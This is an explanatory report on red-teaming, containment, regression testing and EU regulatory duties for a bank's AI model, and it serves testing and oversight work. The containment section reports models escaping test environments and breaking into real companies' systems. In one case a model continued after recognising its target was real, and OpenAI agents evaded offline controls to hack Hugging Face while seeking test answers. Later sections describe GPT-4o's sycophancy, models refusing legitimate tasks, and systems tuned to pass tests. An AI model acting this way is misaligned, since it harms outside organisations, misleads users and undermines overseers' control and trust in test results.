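Security teams can limit a release instead of fully approving or blocking it. According to Ofcom, OpenAI limited the release of Voice Engine, a system that generates speech, after small-scale tests suggested a high risk of misuse. The bank can likewise launch without file uploads.

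| Finding | After repair | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's balance | Model still asks, account tool always refuses | Launch |
| Hidden instruction in an invoice | 2 successes in 300 by informed testers | Launch without uploads, repair and test again |
| Forbidden savings advice | 3 conversations in 300 | Accept for three months, with monitoring |

The head of security recommends a decision, but the executive responsible for the assistant signs it. That executive is accountable for the consequences and can weigh them against the effects of a delay, which testers can't judge well. Compliance staff can object, and disputes go to the bank's risk committee. Organisations divide these responsibilities differently, but no one whose bonus depends on the launch date should be able to accept a serious risk alone.

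When the bank accepts a risk, it writes down what could happen, why it isn't fixing the problem now and who is responsible for the risk. For the savings advice, the record should include the uncertainty in the estimated failure rate. Three failures in 300 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or between 20 and 290 bad recommendations in 10,000 conversations. The bank has staff read a sample of these conversations every week and sets a number of failures at which it will withdraw the feature.

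The acceptance expires after three months, or sooner if the supplier changes the model or the assistant gains a new tool. The record also needs to include risks the supplier accepted. Under ETSI's standard, the supplier has to tell the bank about threats it couldn't resolve, and the bank shares those threats once it launches the assistant. Engineers save tests for all three findings, including those they consider fixed.

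### Keeping the test contained

All of this depends on the test copy being separate from the outside world. In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that models under test had reached the systems of real organisations. One warning had come in April, when Anthropic disclosed that testers had told an early version of its Mythos model to try to break out of a closed test environment, and that it had done so and emailed a researcher (Fortune, 2026).

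Google's incidents happened in May, during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and the test environment had internet access by mistake. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model got into three companies' systems and stopped when it recognised they were real. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said the incidents did no damage and that it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment.

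Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, again in exercises involving Irregular, in which models entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these runs by searching 141,006 old ones after OpenAI's disclosure. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

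Anthropic's instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Here models mistook the real world for a test, the reverse of the problem of models recognising a test. One model recognised that its target was real and continued. Another suspected this but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The newest model stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were not controlled comparisons. Still, they show a drawback of realistic tests, which is that a model has more trouble telling when it has left the test if the test closely resembles the real world.

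According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents got around the controls meant to keep them offline during cybersecurity tests in July. They exchanged messages through a shared internal service and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A main reason was that they were looking for answers to their test tasks. The tests had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were among those 198.

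Developers often remove safeguards during such tests to find out what the model itself can do. Anthropic points out that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. OpenAI had also not been running its monitor of the models' written reasoning during these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. One of its teams had seen some of the warning signs in late May, but the staff who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand their significance.

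OpenAI now requires this monitoring for tests in which its more capable models use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The bank's assistant is much less dangerous, but its team can take similar precautions. Before the first attack, someone should try to reach the internet and the bank's live systems from the test copy. The instructions should list what is in scope, and a person should watch the logs while the tests run. The contract with any outside tester should also specify who checks the barriers, because a source told Axios that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

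### The EU inquiry

On July 31, Foo reported in the Reuters article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the European Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies. Two days later, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against developers of such models. On September 1, the Commission announced requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). In October, it disclosed that the office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office sent these after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. It is unclear whether these were among the requests announced in September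 or were separate, later ones.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that by December 6 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The reports do not name Google as a target.

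Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Act exempts research, and Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes it in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) as product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market. The Commission replies that developers of advanced models must manage serious risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. If the Commission's reading prevails, regulators will be able to examine both how well a developer contained its tests and what the tests found.

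## How do developers use tests to catch failures that return?

The bank's assistant is now live without file uploads, and its engineers have saved a test for each of the three findings. A regression test is a saved test that engineers rerun after a change to see whether a known failure has returned or something that used to work has broken. In ordinary software, a repaired fault usually stays repaired until someone edits the code around it. But the bank's assistant depends on a model that another company controls, so a failure can return even when nobody at the bank has changed anything.

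### Changes that can bring a failure back

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of a system where a change should trigger regression tests: the model, the prompts, the sampling settings, the ordinary code, the tools and the filters. A change to the documents should also trigger them, because the assistant's search function adds documents to the model's input.

| Change | How a failure could return at the bank |
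|---|---|
| New model version | The new model obeys a kind of hidden instruction that the old one ignored |
| Edited instructions | A line asking for friendlier answers weakens the ban on recommending accounts |
| New documents | A marketing page praises one savings account, and the assistant repeats the praise as advice |
| New tool | A tool for joint accounts lacks the identity check that engineers added to the account tool |
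| Changed filter | An update meant to block fewer harmless links lets harmful ones through |
| Supplier's silent update | The model's behaviour changes under the same name, and nobody runs the tests |

Even a small edit to a system prompt can make a model's output worse. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of its programming assistant, Claude Code, to make it less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction made the assistant's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. The company's tests had not at first reproduced this problem or two others that users were reporting. According to InfoQ (2026), the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality, and staff had been using different builds from the public.

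A new model can also be more accurate on average but do worse on important cases. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) made an early case for regression testing of hosted models in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*. They had five OpenAI models classify comments as toxic or harmless, using four prompts, and treated each move from an older model to a newer one as an update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations. Even when it rose, the newer model almost always got at least one answer wrong that the older model had got right. On one of the two datasets, 90% of the new errors involved toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the cases.

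Those models are long obsolete and the study covers a single task, so its percentages can't be used to predict what an update would do today. But it shows why one overall score is not enough. Ma and colleagues recommend comparing versions on groups of related cases, which they call slices. The bank could have one slice for requests about other people's accounts and another for savings advice.

### Updates without notice

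A bank can ask for a dated model version, which the supplier presents as fixed, and record that version with every answer. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends both steps for industrial systems but warns that providers may still change hosted models without notice. An undated name offers less protection. For example, GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates by May 2025 (Willison, 2025).

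Even a dated model name does not identify everything that produces an answer. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 "fingerprints", codes that OpenAI attaches to replies to identify the configuration that produced them. Each of the four dated names returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints. OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers, so a new fingerprint may reflect a hardware change that does not affect the answers.

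In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in the output itself. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" to 189 model services and recorded the probabilities that each reported for the first token of its reply. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, none of them among OpenAI's 19 services. No provider confirmed a change. The researchers set a high threshold for detection, so they probably missed small changes. The two studies cover different months, but their results are compatible if most of OpenAI's configuration changes barely affect the output.

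At GPT-4.1 prices, an hourly check of this kind costs about 14 cents a year. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large marketplace reported the probabilities the check needs. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text and costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method. Neither method shows what changed or whether the change matters. The bank can run the full regression suite whenever one of these methods detects a change, and also on a schedule in case it misses one.

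Engineers who run a test too few times can mistake random variation for an unannounced update. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report in *Test Before You Deploy* that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. They suggest that the provider had changed something. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and some prompts passed on some runs and failed on others, so random variation could also explain the result.

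### Turning a finding into a test

To turn the branch-manager finding into a test, an engineer first removes one part of the conversation at a time to see which parts the attack needs. This is slow for an attack that works only 3% of the time, because each shortened version has to be tried about 100 times. The engineer should also keep the original conversation, in case the attack needs one of the removed parts to work on another model.

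The engineer then writes down the safe behaviour: the account tool returns nothing about another customer, the reply contains none of that customer's data, and the assistant offers help with the customer's own accounts. The test should check these conditions rather than compare the reply with a saved answer, because a good reply can take many forms.

A person should decide what counts as safe, because a test generated from the system's current behaviour can preserve a fault. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) measured this problem in ordinary software. The researchers inserted 60,780 faults into 145 past code changes and had language models write regression tests for the faulty code. Depending on the set-up, the tests recorded between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults as correct behaviour, so they would fail when someone repaired the code. The researchers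 assumed that developers accepted the tests without checking them.

The next step is to add variants of the attack and harmless near-matches. The bank could change the claimed role to a police officer, ask for an address instead of a balance, or translate the request into Polish. A near-match resembles the attack but should be answered, such as a real branch manager asking for her own balance, or a customer asking how to get legal authority over his mother's account. Without near-matches, an assistant that refused every message containing the words "branch manager" would pass.

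Each test also needs an owner who investigates when it fails and updates it when the product changes. If the bank introduces joint accounts, for example, a test that forbids access to any account opened by someone else will start to fail even when the access is legitimate.

The scorer must stay the same across versions, because a correction like the one NVISO's reviewer made would look like a regression if it came between two releases. When the bank has to replace its scorer, it should also run the new one on saved replies from the previous release.

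To test an agent's tools, engineers can save part of a failed run. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records each call an agent makes to its model or a tool, then replays some of those calls from the recording and runs the others with new code. The bank could replay the model's forbidden request for the neighbour's account and send it to the current version of the account tool. If the tool returns the balance, the test fails. The engineers can run this test after every change at almost no cost, without waiting for the model to repeat its mistake.

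Chawla and Koul tested the method on six simulated incidents, such as an oversized refund and a deleted file. The tests failed on all six faulty tools and passed on the repaired ones. The researchers then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests missed 110 because the recorded input either never reached the changed code or gave the same result. One recording therefore covers only one route to a failure. It also cannot show whether a new model would make the forbidden request more often.

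### Zhou's framework for regulated software

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) organises a test suite around six categories of risk. Its examples come from an assistant that helps staff use clinical research software.

| Risk category | Example of a failure | Main kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Mixes old and current procedures | Questions with answers checked by experts |
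| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Comments on treatment when it should only explain the software | Requests that it should refuse or redirect |
| Privacy and security | Repeats identifiers it should keep hidden | Invented personal data and hidden instructions |
| Bias and unfairness | Gives large academic centres fuller guidance than small community sites | Paired prompts that differ in one characteristic |
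| Instability under change | Refuses less reliably after a change of model | A frozen regression suite run on each version |
| Adversarial use and misuse | Obeys commands planted in logs | Red teaming |

Zhou's method for the last category has two stages. In the exploration stage, people or programs search for new ways to make the system fail. In the consolidation stage, the team turns selected successful attacks into repeatable tests and adds them to the suites for the other categories. The bank, for example, would add its branch-manager attack to the privacy suite. Red teaming keeps adding new cases to the regression suite, and because the suite checks for known failures, the red team doesn't have to search for them again.

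The frozen suite runs whenever the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of search results or a large part of the document collection changes. The bank would also need to run it when it adds tools or filters. It would need to add a test category for over-refusal (refusing legitimate requests), because Zhou checks for weakened refusals but not excessive ones.

The clinical-research case illustrates the framework but does not test it. Zhou promises a case study in the abstract and refers readers to a section that the paper does not contain. The paper gives only example failures, with no count of tests run, failures found or incidents prevented. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the framework across several organisations or uses, and that the framework sets no metrics or thresholds. A bank can use it as a checklist to find gaps in its test suite, but has to decide how many failures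 should stop a release.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose the bank's test suite has grown to 400 cases and its supplier offers a new model. Engineers run every case once on the old model and once on the new one. The old model fails 12 cases and the new one fails 22.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 374 | 14 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 8 |

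A common statistical test for two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.08, which means that if the versions were equally good, a gap of at least ten failures in either direction would appear about 8% of the time. Many teams require a p-value below 0.05, so they would conclude that the new version might be no worse.

That calculation doesn't account for both versions being tested on the same cases. With separate samples, one version might look worse because it happened to get harder cases, and the test has to allow for that, but here the difficulty is the same for both. Only the 18 cases with different results help show which version is worse, since both versions passed 374 of the others and failed the remaining 8.

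If the versions were equally good, each of those 18 cases would be as likely to change from fail to pass as from pass to fail, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction:

p = 2 × (3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.03

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 14, 15, 16, 17 or 18 heads in 18 tosses. Chance alone would typically change the gap by about 5.7 failures if the samples were separate, but by only about 4.2 if they use the same cases. A gap of ten is therefore stronger evidence of a regression than it first appeared.

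*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a one-sided form of this test, which checks only for deterioration. It would give the bank a p-value of about 0.015. The bank should choose between the two forms before it sees the results, because switching afterwards would make a regression look more certain than it is.

Some of the 18 changes are probably noise. When Kübler and colleagues at Amazon ran one model twice with identical settings, 1.3% of its scores changed, which would be about five cases in a suite of 400. The McNemar test allows for this because random changes should go equally often in both directions. But it can't show which of the 14 new failures are real, so engineers should rerun all 18 cases many times on both versions.

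The test also assumes that the cases are independent. If all 14 new failures are variants of one invoice attack, the bank has found one weakness, and the p-value greatly overstates the evidence for a general decline. The test gives every failure the same weight, whatever its severity, so a new version that fixed 14 clumsy answers and introduced four data leaks would count as an improvement.

A small suite can easily miss a modest decline. If 10% of results change between versions, a suite of 100 cases has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a fall of three percentage points, according to Kübler and colleagues' formula. An 80% chance requires nearly 700 cases. A p-value above 0.05 may therefore mean only that the suite was too small.

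To save money, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping cases whose results are unlikely to change. They ran a set of 12,032 questions ten times with some randomness and found 5,604 whose result never varied. Dropping those nearly halved the set, which still included more than 85% of the cases whose results changed when they compressed the model. Dropping such cases is riskier when switching to a different model. Ma and colleagues found that 63.8% of new errors occurred on cases where the models seemed completely certain, giving the same answer in repeated runs. The bank should keep any case whose failure would be serious, even if the assistant passes it reliably.

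### Release gates

The bank uses these results at its release gate to decide whether to launch. Without a rule that covers a problem, a flawed model can be released, as happened at OpenAI in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on April 25 made the model so eager to please that it validated doubts and fuelled anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company as saying it had no deployment evaluation for this behaviour. Expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it because users who tried it responded well. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that the company later said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

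Some failures need stricter rules than others. In an example for a programming assistant, Chishti and colleagues allow no security violations or formatting errors, but require only a 95% pass rate on complex database code. The bank could set its gates similarly.

| What the bank tests | Rule |
|---|---|
| Another customer's data leaves the assistant | Any confirmed failure blocks the release |
| Forbidden savings advice | The failure rate must be clearly below 3% |
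| Legitimate requests, including near-matches | The new version must not refuse clearly more of them than the old one |
| Cases that sometimes pass and sometimes fail | Engineers repeat them until the result is clear or the budget runs out |

Even with zero tolerance for failures, the bank's tests can miss one. The invoice attack worked in 2 of 300 attempts. At that rate, a single run would miss it more than 99% of the time, and a set of 300 runs would miss it about 13% of the time. The bank needs many runs to test attacks on the model, but far fewer to test the account tool, which is ordinary code.

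If the bank tolerates a failure at a low rate, it should allow for uncertainty when measuring that rate. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds an "inconclusive" verdict to the usual pass and fail. With a limit of 3%, three instances of forbidden advice in 300 conversations would narrowly pass, because the true rate is probably below 2.9%. Twenty would fail. Nine would be inconclusive, since the true rate could be from about 1.4% to 5.6%, and the engineers would run more conversations. They can stop as soon as the evidence is clear, provided they use a statistical method designed for repeated checks. Otherwise, each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. In Bhardwaj's own experiments, such a method reduced the number of runs by 78%.

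The gate on legitimate requests matters because a model can pass every attack test by refusing more. Chishti and colleagues count increased refusals as harmful drift. In their small trial, three Claude models returned empty data on one task because of security concerns, while an older, smaller model completed it. If a new version of the bank's assistant stops two leaks but refuses to tell 5% of customers their own balance, the bank should send it back for repair.

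Running every test after each edit would be too slow, so the bank needs a fast set for every change and a full set for every release. The fast set could include replays of past tool failures and a few cases from each slice. According to Promptfoo, Discord required an evaluation for every change to the prompts or workflow of its chatbot Clyde, and automated the process as much as possible. The full set adds all the variants, repeated runs and human review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each new deployment pass every test made from past attacks.

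Zhou suggests that minor prompt changes might need only part of the test suite. Anthropic's experience is a reason for caution, since one added instruction helped cause a decline that its tests missed. InfoQ reports that Anthropic now plans to run broader tests for each model after every change to the system prompt, and to release changes gradually.

When time is short, engineers can start with the slices most likely to have regressed. CASPER runs a few cases from each slice on the new version, compares the logs with those from the old version, and ranks the slices by how much the signs of failure have increased. In tests on software repair, following this ranking found affected slices sooner than testing in random order. Muse and colleagues did not test CASPER on attacks, so the bank should use the ranking only to decide what to run first, and still run every serious case.

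### The cost of false alarms

If a gate tests 20 slices separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has about a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Lowering the chance to 0.25% per slice brings the total back to about 5%, but the gate will miss more real regressions. The bank can reduce this problem by using fewer, larger slices and by rerunning any failed slice before blocking the release.

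Each false alarm takes an engineer's time and can delay a security repair in the same release. Bhardwaj cites research attributing 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects to tests that pass and fail without any change in the code. Engineers who see many such failures learn to rerun the test until it passes, which lets real failures through the gate. Fixing the number of reruns in advance and counting every result prevents this.

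More runs reduce false alarms but cost more money. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a fall of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, so a suite of 50 scenarios needs 5,000 runs. Complex agent tasks are at the expensive end of the range, at $5 to $15 per run, so one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each, and the bank's short conversations probably cost closer to that.

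### Suites that go stale

If a test suite always passes, the assistant may be safe, or the tests may no longer resemble real attacks. *CART* (2026) compared replaying a fixed set of attacks with running a program that used each result to choose the next attack. The program found more failures in every model compared, and the gap was largest for agents. But only a fixed set can show that a particular old failure has not returned.

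People can also tune a system to its tests without intending to cheat. An engineer who sees that the assistant fails when someone claims to be a branch manager may add a line about branch managers to the system prompt. The test then passes, but a customer who claims to be a regional director still gets the balance. If the bank sends its failed prompts to the supplier, the supplier may train the next model on them. After that, the prompts will no longer show whether the model resists that type of attack in general. Ristea and Mavroudis consider a more deliberate case in which a provider changes its model and tunes the new one to give the old answers to known test questions.

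Held-out cases help to detect repairs that work only on the tests the engineers have seen. The bank's testers write new variants of each finding, keep some away from the engineers and the supplier, and run those only before a release. If the assistant fails 1 of 200 open cases and 14 of 200 similar held-out ones, the repairs probably fit the wording of the open tests and little else. Once the engineers have read a held-out case to fix the failure, it belongs in the open set, and the testers must write another. Even a pass or fail result reveals something about the held-out cases if the engineers can try as often as they like, so the bank should limit how often it runs them.

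The testers also need to refresh the suite with attacks from new red-team exercises, published research and real incidents. Harder cases will raise the failure rate even if the assistant hasn't changed, so the bank should keep a core of old cases for comparison over time. It should also run each new case on the current model before switching to the next one, because the supplier may withdraw the old model, and then nobody can check whether a failure is new.

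## What must testing show to regulators and auditors?

Regulators and auditors judge an organisation against its duties, so how much a test result helps them depends on how each duty is worded.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to attack them and document the attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attack, and testing is one way to show that they do. Voluntary standards, such as ETSI's, bind only organisations that adopt them or promise a customer that they will.

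Suppose the bank has a subsidiary in Ireland that offers the same assistant, so EU law applies there. The table adds two US state laws on frontier models (the most capable ones) and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Adversarial testing, with documentation | Since August 2, 2025, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
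| AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | A published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar publication, and faster incident reports | From January 1, 2027 |
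| DORA | Banks and other financial firms | A testing programme for computer systems | Since January 17, 2025 |
| ETSI and ISO/IEC standards | Organisations that adopt them | Whatever the standard specifies | By choice or contract |

### Article 55: a duty to attack

Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are models at the frontier of capability whose failures could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations. The experts who led drafting of a code of practice for developers of these models assumed the duties would fall on only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

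*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". A developer that attacked its model for months but kept no records would therefore break the rule. The testing must aim to identify and reduce systemic risks. The article sets no minimum number of attacks or maximum success rate.

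In the bank's case, this duty falls on its supplier, if the supplier's model is capable enough. The Act requires the supplier to describe its adversarial testing in documentation that regulators can request. The supplier must also help companies that build on the model to understand its capabilities and limitations, but the information it must give them does not include adversarial test results, so the bank may never see them.

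Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### Article 15: a duty to reach a result

*Article 15*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lives. They must withstand outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what the systems do or produce. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention red teaming or prompt injection, although an instruction hidden in an invoice is arguably an input designed to cause a mistake.

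A developer could hardly show that a system resists attack without attacking it. Other parts of the Act make some testing compulsory. Article 9 requires tests before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance, much like the bank's release gate, and the technical documentation must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. But the developer chooses the metrics, and a court may have to decide what "appropriate" means for a system that fails twice in 300 attempts. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in how both Article 15 and Article 55 handle these subjects.

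The bank's assistant is probably not high-risk while it only answers questions and looks up payments. It would become high-risk if the bank used it to judge who should get a loan, because the Act puts systems that assess people's creditworthiness in that category (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

Article 15 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it a week before that date. Article 15 will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. One stated reason for the delay is that technical standards were late. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their developers significantly change the design.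 If the bank launched a loan-screening assistant in November 2027, Article 15 would not apply to it until such a change, and the regulation does not specify whether replacing the underlying model would count as one.

### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice" in guidance on the powers it gained on August 2, 2026. If these discussions fail, the Commission can request information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce risks, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer can also be liable for supplying misleading information, so reporting an inflated test result could itself be an offence.

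Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

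*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission, when evaluating a model, to request its weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may order the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which also keeps their prompts out of the model's later training. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

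The AI Office would still not supervise the bank's assistant. Its exclusive authority over finished systems mainly covers those built by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same group. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) adds that this authority excludes systems used by financial institutions under sectoral rules. The bank would answer to national authorities, usually its financial supervisor. Ireland has set up its authorities, but the Future of Privacy Forum found in summer 2026 that several other countries had yet to appoint theirs.

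### The Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves most practical questions open, and the Safety and Security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, answers many of them. The Commission published the Code in July 2025, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Signing is voluntary. Developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Meeting such a standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. Following the Code gives weaker assurance, and its opening page states that doing so is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

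Measure 1.2 sets two levels of testing. Developers run lighter evaluations, often automated, throughout a model's life at trigger points they define and justify in advance. A trigger could be a date, an amount of training, a wider group of users or access to a new tool. These tests don't have to meet the Code's full quality requirements. They are meant to show when the developer needs to look more closely, as the bank's fast regression tests do between releases.

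The developer must carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and again when something seriously weakens the case for its safety. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and repeats the process. The Code lists examples of suitable tests, including red teaming, benchmarks and simulations, and requires some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

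Every full assessment must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code mentions privacy and discrimination as possible examples. But a customer obtaining a neighbour's balance is not a systemic risk, so the bank's supplier could follow the entire chapter without testing for anything like the branch-manager trick.

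The Code also lets each developer decide how much risk it will accept. For the four compulsory risks, the developer sets measurable tiers, usually in terms of what a model can do, and explains why staying within them is safe enough. It must leave a safety margin for weak tests and for protections that attackers might defeat. The Code sets no fixed numerical limit, but a developer that chose lenient tiers would have to justify them to the AI Office.

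### The Model Report

Before releasing a model, the developer writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. Seven measures govern it.

| Measure | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | Describe how it built the model, how people use it, its versions and its intended behaviour, including the system prompt |
| 7.2 | Explain why the risks are acceptable, what would overturn that conclusion and how it decided to proceed |
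| 7.3 | Document the risks, the test methods and results, and the protections with their limitations |
| 7.4 | Include available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or explain why no outsider evaluated the model |
| 7.5 | Report developments that change the wider risks, such as a model's reasoning becoming harder for people to read |
| 7.6 | Update the report when the case for safety weakens, and normally every six months for its most capable models |
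| 7.7 | Give the AI Office the report by the day of release, with redactions only where national security law requires them |

Measure 7.2 requires the report to contain an argument as well as results, and the developer must name the conditions under which that argument would fail. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe because it cannot complete a cyberattack without expert help. If a new tool let the model complete one without that help, the developer would have to revise the report. A low attack success rate can support such an argument, but the developer must still explain why the attacks were strong enough and why the remaining failures are tolerable.

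Measure 7.3 covers details that published success rates often omit. The developer must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, describe the tasks and explain how it scored them. It must state how it drew out the model's abilities and compare results across versions and settings. It must also compare the model's risks with protections in place to its risks at full capability. That would let the AI Office see whether the model is harmless in itself or depends on a filter that someone might bypass.

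For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. Random choice prevents the developer from showing only its best transcripts. Five samples are more useful for checking what kind of test the developer ran than for checking how often an attack succeeds. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time, five samples have only about a 10% chance of including a success, compared with about 87% for a hundred samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must also include any transcripts that shaped its understanding of a risk.

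The rules on updates partly address models that change without notice. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously weakens its safety case, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must make other updates to the report within a reasonable time, and then has five business days to send them to the AI Office. The bank receives no copy, and a change that invalidates the bank's test results might not affect the developer's argument about systemic risks.

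The full report due at release can also arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The developer must still send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider risks. Until the full report arrives, the model can be on sale while the regulator has the conclusions but not the test results.

### What makes an evaluation good enough

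Appendix 3 requires full evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the conditions of the test. Samwald and colleagues suggest showing it with large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, repeated runs under different conditions and close reading of transcripts. Developers can also keep test questions out of the training data and check for bias in human labels.

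External validity means results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test. A developer can support this by recording how the test environment differs from real use. A bank following the same principle would note that its test copy used an imitation account tool that granted every request. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The Code suggests demonstrating this through independent replication or by securely giving the AI Office the data and code.

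These are sound criteria, but Appendix 3 sets no numerical thresholds for them, such as a minimum number of attempts or a maximum error rate for scorers. If a developer reports no successes in 300 attacks, the AI Office could still reasonably ask why it didn't run 3,000.

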